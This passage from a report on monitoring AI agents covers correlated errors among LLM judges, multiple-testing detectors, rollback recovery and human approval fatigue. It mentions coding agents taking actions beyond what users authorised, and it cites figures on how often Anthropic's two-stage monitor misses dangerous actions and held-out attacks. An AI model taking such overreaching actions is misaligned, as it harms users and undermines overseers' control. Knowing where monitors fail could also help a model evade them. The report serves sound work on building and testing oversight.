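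All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but the number of effective votes was just as low on a task where the panel was right 89% of the time.

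In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. Mixing cheap and expensive judges doesn't help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two kinds made mistakes on the same items, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a self-consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find, so more comparison between models can't solve the problem.

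A second check is most useful when it brings new information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that had the source document with judges that didn't. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound ones accepted. Guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge with the document scored 0.78, well above the 0.59 of the best judge without it, so giving a weaker judge the source helped more than switching to a stronger judge.

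### What multiple testing offers

When several scores are available, flagging a text whenever any one of them looks extreme multiplies the false alarms. Four independent scores with a 10% false alarm rate each would flag 34% of sound texts. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a statistical procedure that limits the total. For each score, it asks how unusual the value would be among answers known to be sound:

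p = (1 + number of sound answers that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of sound answers)

It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For four scores and a 10% limit, it flags the text if the smallest is at most 1.2%, the second at most 2.4%, the third at most 3.6% or the fourth at most 4.8%. The full version is slightly stricter, to allow for a limited number of sound answers. If a text has p-values of 2%, 3%, 3.5% and 30%, no score is extreme enough on its own, but the three lowest together raise the alarm because the third is below 3.6%. The limit holds even if the scores depend on each other.

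The researchers tested the combination on two sets of questions and four models. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 57% to 71% of problem questions in one set and 82% to 91% in the other. It beat all four individual scores in only three of the eight tests, but it was never more than 4.5 percentage points behind the best. The individual score based on shared wording came first in two tests and last in five, so the main benefit of combining the scores is protection against relying on the wrong one.

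For these tests, the researchers adjusted the thresholds until the false alarm rate was 10%, so the catch rates weren't measured on the version with the guaranteed limit. All four scores also measure disagreement among the same 20 sampled answers, so combining them doesn't help detect self-consistent errors.

### Which check to run where

The following order is a synthesis of the evidence in earlier sections. No study has tested all of it together.

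| Check | Where to use it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Surface measures | Throughout | Loops and abrupt changes of subject |
| Resampling | Where the text commits to a name, number or plan | Errors that change from sample to sample |
| Evidence | Claims that later steps rely on | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| A person | Before anything irreversible | Judgement about what the user wanted |

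The order runs roughly from least to most resource-intensive. In Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark, the best detector varied with the task and the model, so an observer should test the order on their own material.

In the five-step search for Joan Pettifer's thesis, surface measures would probably find nothing. The agent commits to Edinburgh in step 3, so the observer would resample there, from the original question rather than the agent's notes. Steps 4 and 5 rely on Edinburgh, so that claim would also need evidence, even if every sample agreed. A person would have to approve an action like paying for a copy of the thesis. A check that takes little compute can flag extra steps for review, but it shouldn't rule any out, because the later checks would then skip the errors it missed.

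The best published figures for checks used in sequence come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a monitor that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions. It is designed to catch actions that go beyond what the user authorised, which is a different problem from drift. A fast filter flags actions, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines them. The second check cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases. Both stages read the same input, and the second can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch anything the first one misses.

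The gain from fewer false alarms is still large. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of alarms from the filter alone would be correct, compared with 17% from the two stages together.

People may not be a reliable final check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, and one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor caught 89%. Testers caught only six of the commands that the monitor allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

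The company was testing its own product with testers who weren't working on their own projects, and it reports no false alarm rates for this test. But the decline over a session is a good reason to ask a person about only a few important actions. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of the agent's plans, although that may be only because plans need changing more often.

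### Testing a monitor before trusting it

The most direct way to test a monitor is to give it texts with known errors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses pairs of runs, one clean and one with errors. For written reports, an observer can take verified texts and make a faulty copy of each.

The copies should contain several kinds of error, including false facts, contradictions and omissions. Follow-on errors take more work to produce. Changing only claim 5 of the Pettifer biography, from Leeds to Edinburgh, would contradict any later mention of Leeds, and that contradiction is easier to catch than real drift. It is better to make the change, cut the text after claim 5, have the model continue from there, and then check which of the new claims are wrong.

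Each sound text should be about as long as the faulty text it is paired with. Otherwise a monitor can do well just by flagging long texts, and the test won't show how often it raises false alarms on long sound ones. The sample also has to be large enough, because a monitor with no false alarms in 59 sound texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 5%.

A monitor should be scored on whether it locates the errors, as well as on its verdict about the whole text. If it flags the Pettifer biography only because of claim 12, the date of death, its verdict is right, but an editor who corrected only that date would still publish four false claims about Edinburgh and an expedition that never happened. Useful measures are the share of each kind of error caught, the share of texts in which the monitor finds the first mistake, and the number of steps between that mistake and the alarm.

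A test set should contain many cases the monitor is likely to get wrong, but then the average result won't match the monitor's performance in real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in real use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of contradictions and 40% of omissions. It will catch 65% of the errors in a test set with equal numbers of each, but only 50% in real use if four-fifths of the errors there are omissions and the rest are contradictions.

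Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones, as in the benchmarks that overstate how well detectors work. Anthropic's two-stage monitor missed 5.7% of invented attempts to leak data and 17% of real overreaching actions, though these were different kinds of action. A good test therefore includes past failures, and some cases should stay hidden from the people adjusting the monitor. Outside testers at Apollo Research withheld a separate set of attacks when testing Anthropic's monitor. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

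### What to do after an alarm

Sometimes the best response to an alarm is to wait. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, followed 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. Without help, the agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and from 32.8% in web tasks, in a median of three. Many of the errors were small, such as typing into the wrong field.

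The chance of recovery falls as the error persists. In desktop tasks, at least half of the recoveries came within two steps, and an error that lasted longer had at most about a 38% chance of resolving itself. Waiting a few steps is therefore reasonable if the agent can't do lasting harm in the meantime. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some but not all, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

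Otherwise, the simplest response is to tell the agent about the problem and let it continue. Nanda and colleagues' monitor does this, and a model judge counted 91% of runs with a single intervention as recovered. That figure overstates how well one intervention works, because a run in which the first failed would often get a second and no longer count as a single-intervention run. About 80% of runs with several interventions recovered. A 15-day randomised comparison provides better evidence. In it, agents with the monitor had fewer failed tool calls, and engineers had to step in less often.

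Those faults were mostly visible behaviour, such as loops and malformed commands, which an agent can stop as soon as it reads an instruction. A false belief is harder to remove, because the text that supports it stays in the context. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 engineering runs that had got stuck. The agents being compared started from identical copies of each failed state. Those that simply continued recovered in 8% of cases. Those that could go back to an earlier point, with their files and context restored and a note about what had gone wrong, recovered in 30%.

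Restarting from scratch worked less well than going back part of the way. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solved 83.1% of tasks by going back part of the way, 78.7% by continuing and 70.8% by restarting with notes from earlier attempts. A full restart throws away correct work. In one task, an agent had repaired a software library and then overwrote some test files by mistake. Restarting brought back the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 attempts met every requirement. Going back to just before the mistake kept both the repairs and the original test files.

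Restoring only part of the state can be worse than letting the agent continue. On the researchers' own set of 82 tasks, agents succeeded 62.2% of the time by continuing and 87.8% with the full method. Success fell to 43.9% when the files weren't restored, probably because the agent's context no longer matched what was on the disk, and to 51.2% when the note about the failed attempt was left out. These agents had an automatic checker that detected exactly when their work had failed, and they chose how far back to go. Gains should be smaller for an observer with an unreliable alarm, especially since restarting at the step a judge named lowered expected success in Shen and colleagues' estimates.

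For a written text, the same approach means deleting everything from the first mistake onwards, adding the correct fact, and having the model write the rest again. In the Pettifer biography, the observer would keep claims 1 to 4, state that she studied at Leeds, and discard claims 5 to 12, including the true ones. If the observer only asks the model to correct claim 5, the other three mentions of Edinburgh may remain.

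None of this undoes what an agent has already done to the outside world. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores files in the agent's workspace, but it does not undo network requests or changes to other services. A restored agent may repeat an action because its context no longer shows that it has already taken it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that agents in current systems can send a payment twice this way. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by recognising repeated requests, but it may miss one that the agent words differently the second time.

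An alarm about an irreversible action has to come before the action. Nanda and colleagues' monitor runs in the background at fixed intervals, and *Cadence* (2026) points out that a serious fault can become impossible to repair before such a check finishes. Anthropic's monitor blocks the action and prompts the agent to find a safer way. It alerts a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually causes only one retry, so the threshold can be lower than if every alarm ended the run.

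If the action has already happened, someone has to deal with its effects separately. When an agent has wrongly refunded a customer, for example, the observer should record the refund, decide whether to reclaim it, and tell the restored agent that the money has gone out.
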